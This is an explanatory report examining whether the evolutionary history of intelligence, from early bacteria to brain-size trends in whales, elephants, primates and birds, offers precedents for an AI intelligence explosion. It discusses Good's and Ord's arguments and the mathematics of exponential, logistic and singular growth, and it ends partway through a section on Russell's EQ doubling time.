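# Has Intelligence Ever Grown Fast and Without Limit? The Evidence from Four Billion Years of Life

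## The question, and how past intelligence is measured

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, escalating rise in intelligence that would follow if a machine could repeatedly improve itself or build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. No intelligence explosion has happened yet, so people who want to know how likely one is have looked for precedents in the history of life on Earth, the only long record of intelligence arising and growing. Some writers find in that history a reason to doubt that an explosion could occur, while others see the rise of humans as an early example of the same thing. Intelligence here means the ability to solve varied problems and reach goals in varied settings.

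### Good's argument and the answer from history

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this remark among the forerunners of the idea of an intelligence explosion. The argument that people still discuss came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good also thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes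 from Irving John Good’s*). No one did, but the argument does not depend on the date.

Good's argument depends on a step he left unstated. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at the design work than its maker. Without this repetition, Good's premises yield only one improved machine. They also don't specify how large each improvement is or how long each round takes, and Ord allows for cases of recursive self-improvement in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

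History contains no case of intelligence growing fast and without limit. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that none of the billions of human brains that have lived has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If a single brain could do it, he reasoned, it would have happened by now over so many trials. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that a system which continually enhances its own capacity for self-improvement has "no known counterpart in the physical world". He grants that existing programs can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but doubts whether such a process could sustain and accelerate itself without people.

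In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) counts "exactly zero instances" of Good's intelligence explosion, but this count covers sixty years of computing, ending in November 2025, rather than the history of life. Writing in August 2026, Ord describes AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. This is well short of an explosion, but it makes the lack of past explosions weaker evidence about the future.

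Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly asked why the same reasoning would not rule out humans. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no primate could ever reach the Moon.

This report tests two readings of the record. In the first, high intelligence was reachable, meaning that living things could get to it from earlier states by a process actually at work, in the time available, but its growth was externally driven and bounded. Natural selection improved intelligence from outside, and biological limits, such as the energy a brain consumes, restricted how far it could grow. In the second, growth at some point became self-driven, rapid and free of any biological limit, because intelligence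 had started to produce more intelligence. Each reading could be right about something different. Brains may have grown under selection while knowledge and tools helped produce more knowledge and tools, in which case the answer would depend on which of these we measured.

### Four billion years in outline

The date of the first life is uncertain by several hundred million years. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds abundant signs of life from 3.5 billion years ago but only tenuous signs in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old, because chemistry without life can leave similar traces. Molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living groups into elapsed time, suggest an earlier date. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact*, used one to estimate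 that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago.

Sensing and movement came early. In *The last bacterial common ancestor encoded a complex flagellum*, Selcuk, Andrianova and colleagues (2026) studied the genes for the flagellum, the rotating filament that many bacteria use to swim. They traced 52 gene families back to the common ancestor of all bacteria, up from 24 in earlier work. The 52 include everything needed to build and run a working motor. Swimming is useful to a cell that can steer, and *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a 2013 modelling study, describes movement up or down a chemical gradient as likely one of the first behaviours in the history of life.

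Researchers disagree about whether this counts as intelligence. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) describes one camp that limits cognition to animals with nervous systems and another that, at the extreme, extends it to all living things, at which point the word becomes too broad to distinguish anything. A bacterium following sugar does reach a goal, but it solves very few problems in very few settings, so it sits near the bottom of the scale under the definition above.

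Animals are much younger. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, multicellular animals arose more than 600 million years ago and nervous systems probably appeared shortly before the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* (2023) reports that Cambrian fossils from all three main branches of the animals with a left and a right side have brains, though biologists still disagree about whether brains arose once or several times. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, dates the origin of our own species to roughly 300,000 years ago and the first clear signs of symbolic behaviour to around 77,000 years ago.

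| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.2 billion years ago | Last common ancestor of all living things, by molecular clock |
| More than 3.2 billion years ago | Bacteria that sense chemicals and swim |
| 600 to 540 million years ago | First nervous systems |
| 520 million years ago | Brains in Cambrian fossils |
| 66 million years ago | Extinction of the dinosaurs other than birds; mammals and birds diversify, and the largest-brained groups appear mostly in the second half of the time since |
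| 7 to 6 million years ago | First hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |
| 5,300 years ago | Writing |

About six-sevenths of the history of life had passed before the first neuron evolved. Later milestones are closer together, which looks like acceleration. Some of that acceleration may be real, but some of it comes from how people choose milestones, because they pick more of them from periods closer to their own.

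The table also follows only the ancestors of one unusual species, and life as a whole may have had no tendency towards intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer behind The Technium, objects to picturing evolution as a ladder because bacteria, cockroaches and humans have all come through the same three billion years of unbroken reproduction and are equally evolved. Klotz adds that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything resembling general intelligence.

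### Reading intelligence from skulls and stones

Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct animals, so they rely on proxies. The most direct is the endocast, a cast of the inside of a skull. Sediment sometimes forms one naturally, but researchers now make most of them digitally from X-ray scans. An endocast's volume gives an estimate of brain size, and its surface can preserve the outline of larger parts of the brain, such as the bulbs that process smell. The size estimate is good for mammals and birds, whose brains nearly fill the skull cavity, but less reliable for many reptiles and fish, whose brains fill much less of it. An endocast does not show how many cells the brain had or how they were connected.

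Large animals have large brains for reasons that have little to do with cleverness, such as more muscle to control and more skin to monitor. To correct for this, Harry Jerison introduced the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body size in a reference group. For mammals, with both masses in grams, Jerison's version is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

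A 65-kilogram person weighs 65,000 grams. Raising that number to the power of two-thirds gives about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 194 grams. If the person's brain weighs 1,350 grams, their EQ is 1,350 ÷ 194, or about 7. A 45-kilogram chimpanzee with a 390-gram brain has an expected brain weight of 152 grams and an EQ of about 2.6.

One weakness of EQ is that it changes with body mass even when the brain stays the same. If the person gains 20 kilograms, the expected brain mass rises to 232 grams and the EQ falls to 5.8, although the brain and what it can do have not changed. Likewise, a lineage that evolves smaller bodies gains EQ without any change in its brain. For fossils, body mass is estimated from bones, and an estimate 30 percent too high lowers the EQ by about 16 percent. EQ also depends on the reference group, so an EQ calculated against birds is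 not directly comparable with one calculated against mammals.

EQ does reflect real differences between animals. Klotz cites a 2007 study by Daniel Sol and colleagues in which bird species with relatively larger brains died at lower rates in the wild, as expected if such brains help with unfamiliar problems. Among primates, though, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that same year that plain brain size predicted success on laboratory tests better than EQ did. A trend in EQ over millions of years is decent evidence that something about brains changed, but EQ is a poor way to rank two species.

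Ravens show why brain mass is a misleading measure of intelligence. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a twentieth of a chimpanzee's. Yet ravens do as well as chimpanzees in a standard test of self-control, in which the animal must reach food in a clear tube through the open end instead of grabbing at the wall. Differences in their brain cells explain much of this. Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the ones from neurons and counts a sample. When Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied it to birds in 2016, they found neurons far smaller and closer together than in primates. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many in its cortex, but its brain is more than three times as heavy.

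That narrows the gap with the chimpanzee but doesn't close it, because a chimpanzee's cortex has perhaps six billion neurons. Either the wiring of a raven's brain makes up for the remaining difference, or the test is too easy to reveal a difference in ability between the two animals. Total neuron counts can also overstate an animal's intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, but nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement among other things. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours.

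Neuron counts for extinct animals are estimates based on other estimates. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel calculated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about three billion neurons in its forebrain, a number comparable to a baboon's. The next year Kai Caspar and colleagues reached a far lower figure from the same bones. They argued that the brain had filled less of the skull and that its neurons were probably spaced more like a reptile's.

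Stone tools are more direct evidence of behaviour than skulls are, and the oldest known, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. They show only the minimum a group could do, because wood, hide and fibre rot, and a group that made clever wooden tools may appear to have made none. Some simple flakes can be made by accident. Long-tailed macaques in Thailand produce such flakes when they crack nuts, and many of these resemble flakes from early hominin sites. Elaborate tools are also hard to interpret, because their maker may have learned from others a technique they could never have invented alone.

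### Brains, individuals and societies

That last difficulty recurs throughout the dispute. Brain size is an amount of tissue, individual ability is what one animal can work out or learn to do, and collective power is what a group can achieve with the knowledge, tools and division of labour its members have inherited. Collective power can change enormously while brains stay the same. Human brains have not grown since the invention of writing, and by Klotz's figures the population of our species went from perhaps a few hundred thousand to more than eight billion in 70,000 years.

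A group's power is also not simply the sum of its members' abilities. In his reply, Yudkowsky cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. People share knowledge slowly when they talk, and a crowd can fail to use most of what its members know.

Chollet switches between these quantities. His premise that no brain has designed a greater intelligence is about individuals working alone. But in the passages MIRI quotes, he argues that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilization, which has long been improving itself at a roughly steady pace. If so, history does contain a self-driven loop, and the disagreement is about its speed.

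Yudkowsky's reply also switches measures. It compares a chimpanzee's brain with a human's, which is three and a half times as heavy, and then measures the difference by rockets. No human could build a rocket alone, so the heavier brain does not by itself explain the achievement. The reply keeps some of its force because chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, yet in millions of years no group of them has built up anything comparable. Some difference between individuals must have let human societies accumulate what they did.

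Good's definition has the same ambiguity. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any single person, but computers are designed by organizations that draw on generations of accumulated engineering. A machine could therefore meet Good's definition and still add only modestly to what a large laboratory already does. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to be more capable than large organizations of humans. Endocasts and EQ describe one animal at a time, so they can't be used to make that comparison.

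## What counts as fast growth and what counts as unbounded growth

How fast a quantity grows doesn't determine whether it ever stops growing, so speed and limits need separate definitions. The usual definitions come from economics and the mathematics of feedback, and they apply equally well to brain mass, population size and machine ability.

### Classes of growth

Let A stand for whatever is growing and t for time. Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with this equation:

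dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows. On the right, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly that speed depends on the current level of A.

| Value of r | Growth | Time A takes to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long at each doubling |
| 1 | Exponential | The same at each doubling |
| More than 1 | Singular | Shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date |

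Values of r between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. If A starts at 1 and k is 1, then after one unit of time A reaches 2 under linear growth and about 2.7 under exponential growth. Under singular growth with r equal to 2, A reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and it passes every finite level before time 1.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this happens only because the equation uses a power of A. If the right side is A × log(A) instead, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Starting from 2.7, A would be about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three.

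The word "accelerating" is ambiguous. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) separates absolute growth, the amount added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added each year. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but is steady in relative terms. It can also be slow. Something that grows by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger.

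The class of growth also depends on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so "intelligence grew exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone names the measure. Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, its logarithm does too.

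### Why a curve with a ceiling looks exponential at first

Most growth that starts out exponential runs into something that slows it, such as crowding or a shortage of food. The simplest description is logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the subtracted term is tiny and the curve is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Suppose A starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000:

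| Year | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After six doublings the curves differ by only 6 percent, and estimates from fossil skulls can easily be off by more than that. If a lineage's brains had grown along the logistic curve, its fossils would show little sign of the ceiling until brain size was quite close to it.

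Human population growth is a real example, and it misled people even though they had much better data. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a growth curve to population estimates covering almost two thousand years in *Doomsday*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates, and the best fit had an exponent of about 2, which means the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Their curve did so on Friday 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way.

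When the exponent is 2, each doubling takes half the time that remains before the infinite date. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time on the curve fell to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The actual population kept up with the curve until the 1990s and was slightly ahead of it in 1994. Then it fell behind, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So a singular curve fitted two millennia of data and predicted the next three decades well, but it did not predict the slowdown that followed.

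### Three meanings of "unbounded"

In the strictest sense, growth is unbounded if A eventually passes every level, however high. Such growth can be slow. If A gains 1 in the first year, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, it will eventually pass every number, but it will take more than 12,000 years to gain 10.

People also call growth unbounded when its ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Ord lists several possible ceilings for a machine. Some are physical, such as the energy of a single star. Others come from a particular technology. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Brains could likewise have a biological ceiling well below any physical one.

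In the most extreme sense, unbounded growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Researchers who use singular models generally think the model will stop matching the world before that date, and that it's useful if it fits a wide range of capabilities until then. Earlier authors took the same view. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads von Foerster's 1960 paper as tongue-in-cheek and says he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down.

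Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite if the system merely stops making mistakes on one kind of task.

History can show how far intelligence rose and whether it levelled off. It can't show that growth has no ceiling, because any finite stretch of growth is also consistent with a ceiling just above the highest level reached. It also can't show that a curve was heading for infinity, since that depends on how the curve would have continued.

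### The singularity hypothesis

Outside mathematics, "singularity" usually means a break in human history rather than a point where a curve becomes infinite. Thorstad follows earlier writers in giving a singularity hypothesis three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It grows through recursive self-improvement until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's fate.

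How much growth this requires varies by author. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a machine that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks the arguments for growth on this scale are too weak, but his definition is useful whether or not he is right. It requires sustained acceleration and a very high ceiling, but not infinite intelligence.

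### Generation time and Ord's theorem

The equations above assume that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next, but real feedback loops take time. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute, and an animal has to grow up before it can reproduce. Ord calls the time taken by one turn of the loop the "generation time", and he argues that it matters more than the size of the gains in deciding whether growth can be singular.

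Suppose each turn of the loop adds some finite amount to A. After any finite number of turns, A is still finite, however large the gains. So A can pass every finite level before some date only if the loop completes infinitely many turns by then.

Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. The generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly enough to keep the total finite.

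But the gains must add up to infinity, or A will level off below some ceiling no matter how many turns take place. The gains don't have to grow to do this. Adding 1 on each turn is enough, and so is adding 1/n on the nth turn.

Growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold, and easily meeting one cannot make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, each turn multiplies A by 2^A, which is explosive by any ordinary standard, but there is no singularity because the generation time on the nth turn is 1/n. In the second, the nth turn adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time is 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster. These generation times add up to about 100.6, so A becomes infinite by then.

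Ord's main example simplifies a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In the example, AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The right-hand column of the table shows the case where every doubling takes two years, perhaps because building a chip factory takes that long however fast the researchers think.

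| Doublings completed | Computer speed | Years elapsed, each doubling taking half as long as the last | Years elapsed, each doubling taking two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 40 |

With shrinking generation times, the twentieth doubling of computer speed finishes about two minutes before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more would follow in those two minutes. Growth is merely exponential if the generation time stays fixed, and computers are only four times faster by the end of that year.

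Larger gains don't change this. Suppose each generation still takes two years, but the factor by which it multiplies speed is the square of the previous one: 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. Speed is then 32,768 times its starting level after eight years and about two billion times after ten. This is faster than exponential growth, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but speed is still finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not evidence of singular growth.

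Solomonoff's own model was continuous and included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years when the computer science community was its normal size, and faster as machines joined it. In the model, the community became infinite in under five years at the highest rate of spending he tried, and in more than 21 years at the lowest. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down, and he instead forecast growth by a factor of at least 100.

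The obvious objection to any such model is that generation times have a minimum. Ord thinks this is very likely true for AI. A program can redesign some of the tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months and developing new chip-making machinery can take decades. A minimum generation time makes singular growth impossible, and he expects growth to settle into a fast exponential before it approaches a limit.

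### What this means for heredity

In living things, the floor on generation time is easy to find. Ord borrowed the term "generation time" from the study of populations, where it means the average age of a parent at the birth of each child. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while people take around 25 years, and neither figure can fall to zero because an organism needs time to grow. It therefore follows from the theorem alone, without fossil evidence, that inherited change can never be singular.

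Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* rejects von Foerster's population curve on similar grounds, arguing that people cannot more than double their numbers in a generation. That limit is too low, since couples who each raise six children would triple the population. But a woman can bear only so many children, and with any fixed maximum, the population can grow at most exponentially.

Heredity could in principle make intelligence grow faster than exponentially, but only if each generation's percentage gain were larger than the last. That might happen if more intelligent animals somehow evolved intelligence faster. The theorem allows this but gives no reason to expect it.

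The 25-year floor also applies only to what parents pass on biologically. One person can teach another a technique in an afternoon, so knowledge can grow with a far shorter generation time than brains can. That generation time still has a floor as long as people are doing the learning.

### Fast per year, per generation or compared with before

Suppose an ability increases by 10 percent every generation. It doubles in a little over seven generations, which take about two and a half hours for a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes and about 180 years for people. The growth rate per generation is the same for both, but the rate per year is hundreds of thousands of times higher for the bacterium.

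Third, growth can be fast compared with earlier growth. If our ancestors' brains had grown by 0.001 percent per generation, they would have taken about 1.7 million years to double in size. If the rate had then risen to 0.01 percent, doubling would have taken about 170,000 years. No individual would have noticed this tenfold acceleration within a lifetime, though it might look like an explosion on a chart of the past four billion years.

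Biologists need the rate per generation to work out how strongly selection acted, while people who worry about having too little time to react to a machine need the rate per year. A machine's progress could be dangerously fast per year even if it didn't accelerate after the initial jump. In one of Ord's examples, AI makes research run ten times faster, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress along an otherwise unchanged curve.

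### Two formal doubts about endless self-improvement

All of these models assume that each system can improve on the last. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) questions whether human-level ability is enough for that. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can build another as intelligent as itself, but it doesn't follow that either people or the machine can build anything better. Hall uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a system can improve itself without limit, and humans might fall just short of it.

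He gives several reasons to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they'll never build an artificial chimpanzee, and human learning slows in adulthood. AM and Eurisko, programs that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts, worked well for a while and then stopped making progress. In general, a system learns quickly only by making strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

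Yet Hall concludes that universality is possible. Evolution builds structures by search, as Lenat's programs did, but it did not stall at single-celled life. Science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit, even though individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans. He infers that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of machines, each as capable as a research scientist, and would therefore start more slowly than many people imagine.

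This inference assumes that no limit exists because nobody has met one so far, but a finite history of science cannot show that. Hall's doubt also does not apply to Solomonoff's example, because Hall deliberately separates a mind's speed from what it can learn, and only the speed changes in that example.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) makes a more radical argument, proving that certain chains of machines designing machines must end. The proof measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than every whole number is ω, followed by ω + 1, and so on. A computer program can serve as a name for an ordinal, and naming very large ones takes pattern-spotting and invention. The paper defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the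 agent knows a valid name.

Suppose that agent X designs agent Y, knows Y's complete code, and knows that Y believes only true things. From the code, X can write a program that lists every ordinal name Y would produce. Because Y's beliefs are true, X knows that every name on the list is valid. The program is therefore itself a valid name for an ordinal larger than any Y can name, so X ranks above Y. If Y designs Z under the same conditions, Z ranks lower still. A descending sequence of ordinals always stops after finitely many steps, so the chain of agents must end.

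The proof assumes that the agents have unlimited time and know every logical consequence of what they know, and its measure covers only mathematical knowledge. In a follow-up, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) accepts that Y could be faster than X and better at practical problems. The proof also fails if two agents each write part of Y and keep their part secret, because neither knows the full code. Alexander compares this to a principle Darwin defended, that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another.

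Even where the proof applies, it rules out an endless chain of successors but allows a long one. An agent at level ω could design a successor at level one million, which could be followed by a million more generations. The proof also requires that X knows Y to be truthful. Real AI development doesn't meet this condition, because engineers today test their systems but can't prove that everything the systems output is true. Evolution is even further from meeting it, because parents don't write or inspect their offspring's genes, and most animals have two parents. The proof therefore sets no limit on how far intelligence can evolve.

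## How the most intelligent animals became more intelligent over 600 million years

For most of its history, life had no brains. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) dates the first cells with a nucleus to between 2.5 and 2 billion years ago and the first multicellular organisms to about 1 billion years ago. Until animals evolved, the most intelligent thing on Earth was probably a cell that could compare the chemicals around it with those it had met a moment before and adjust its swimming in response.

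Part of the reason may be that microbes form new species less often than animals do. The palaeontologist Nicholas Butterfield has argued that microbes spread so widely and in such huge numbers that their populations rarely stay isolated long enough to form new species. Animals are large enough for a mountain range or a strait to separate their populations. They also dig up the seabed and hunt one another, so each new species creates new problems for others to solve.

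After animals appeared, the maximum level of intelligence that any species had reached by a given date rose. An average over all life would barely have changed, because most organisms are still microbes.

### Eight origins of social, tool-using intelligence

As far as fossils and living species indicate, animals existed for more than 500 million years before any of them combined good general problem-solving with a complex social life and the use of tools. At least eight lineages have done so in roughly the last 100 million years.

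| Lineage | Approximate date | Example of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Within the last 100 million years | Some octopuses carry shells to use later as shelters |
| Parrots | 40 to 30 million years ago | Goffin's cockatoos make sets of tools and use them in sequence |
| Elephants | 30 to 8 million years ago | Elephants break off branches to swat flies |
| New World monkeys | After 27 to 21 million years ago | Capuchins crack nuts with stones |
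| Whales and dolphins | 20 to 15 million years ago | Some dolphins carry sponges while foraging |
| Apes | Within the last 18 million years | Chimpanzees fish for termites with stems |
| Old World monkeys | Within the last 18 million years | Long-tailed macaques crack nuts with stones |
| Crows | Within the last 15 million years | New Caledonian crows make hooked probes |

The dates are rough because tool use rarely leaves fossils. Researchers infer the dates from family trees and from the sizes and shapes of the brains of extinct animals.

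Whales have one of the better records. Stephen Montgomery and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the last common ancestor of whales and hippos had an EQ of about 0.47, less than half the mammalian average. The first fully aquatic whales had a similar EQ. By about 35 million years ago, the common ancestor of living whales had reached about 1.4, and a second rise began 20 to 15 million years ago in the group that includes dolphins. Some dolphins now have an EQ of 4 to 5, higher than that of any primate except humans.

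Lori Marino, Dan McShea and Mark Uhen made the first attempt to trace the EQ of toothed whales, a measure of relative brain size, over 50 million years, according to the Space.com article *Intelligence Gathering*. They found that EQ rose twice, and a fall in body size contributed to the earlier rise. *Implications of Brain Evolution* (2022) notes that scholars often use relative brain size to argue that whales and dolphins are extremely intelligent. However, EQ is a poor way to rank species.

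Elephants started even lower. *Moeritherium*, an early relative that lived about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2. Brains and bodies grew in step until about 30 million years ago, when brains began to grow faster. The common ancestor of elephants and mammoths, about 8 million years ago, probably had an EQ ten times that of *Moeritherium*. At that rate, EQ doubled roughly every 8 million years over 27 million years. The highest known value in the group, about 4, belongs to a dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily half a million years ago, though much of that is due to its tiny body.

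Xijun Ni and colleagues studied primates using a version of EQ that corrects for how closely species are related. They estimated that the ancestors of both New World and Old World monkeys had an EQ of about 1. Spider monkeys, capuchins and most apes now fall between 3 and 4, so EQ rose separately in the two branches after they split more than 36 million years ago.

*Archaeopteryx*, a bird that lived 150 million years ago, had a brain no larger for its size than those of its dinosaur relatives. Long afterwards, parrots and crows reached relative brain sizes comparable to those of apes. Daniel Ksepka and colleagues found in 2020 that parrots' bodies shrank relative to their brains, while crows' bodies and brains both grew, with the brains growing faster. The oldest known crow fossils are about 15 million years old and come from small birds. Fossils resembling modern crows appear only in the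 last 5 million years or so.

Octopuses have no useful EQ because the formula rests on comparisons among vertebrates. Their last common ancestor with us lived nearly 600 million years ago and probably had no brain, which makes them the clearest case of intelligence evolving independently. The folded brains of coastal octopuses seem to have evolved later, after their ancestors had lost their protective shells and had to survive among fish. The evidence comes from relatives with simpler brains. The nautilus, a distant cousin that kept its shell, has a simple ring of nerve tissue around its gullet, and the vampire squid, a closer relative, has a small, smooth brain. Octopuses are also the least social of the eight, since many species live mostly alone.

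The skulls of earlier animals make it unlikely that they were just as intelligent as later ones and left no sign of it. Troodontids, which had the largest brains for their body size of any dinosaurs except birds, had EQs similar to those of ostriches and chickens. Pterosaurs had lower EQs than all living birds, and the dolphin-shaped ichthyosaurs had brains with the size and structure typical of reptiles.

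The bird and mammal cases would be less independent if both groups had inherited the same advanced circuits from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tested this by comparing how brain circuits that process sensory information develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do similar work in birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times, in different regions and through different sequences of gene activity. The researchers concluded that the similarities probably evolved separately.

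Another 2025 study, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, complicates this. They found that in the pallium, the part of the forebrain where ravens pack their neurons, birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals onward, had diverged in most regions but not in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Birds and mammals therefore evolved different advanced circuits from partly shared components. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has objected that because animals inherited shared components, the repeated evolution of intelligence is weaker evidence of a general tendency towards it, though this objection applies least to octopuses.

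### Bodies before brains

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out all dinosaurs except birds and left mammals with few large competitors. If intelligence had been the mammals' main advantage, their relative brain size might have risen straight away. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues tested this in 2022 by scanning the skulls of mammals from before and after the extinction, including newly found fossils from the first 10 million years of recovery.

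Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster than their brains as they took over vacant ways of life. Several lineages independently began to evolve larger brains for their size, but not until about 10 million years after the asteroid impact. Much of this growth was in regions that handle the senses. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that large bodies were enough while food and space were plentiful, and that better brains became an advantage once ecosystems had filled up and competition had increased.

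So large brains did not cause the mammals' rise, at least at first. The delay also fits external selection better than a process in which intelligence drives its own growth. Mammals had their brains throughout those 10 million years, but relative brain size started rising only when their surroundings changed.

### Russell's doubling time

In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell put a number on how fast the maximum had risen. He treated an animal with twice the EQ as twice as intelligent, and fitted a line to the highest EQs he could find or estimate for different dates over the past half a billion years:

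ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23

Here t is time in millions of years before the present, and ln is the natural logarithm. Today t is 0, so the right-hand side is 0.0135 × 531 − 6.23, or about 0.94, which gives an EQ of about 2.6.

| Millions of years ago | Maximum EQ on Russell's line |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.003 |
| 400 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 2.6 |

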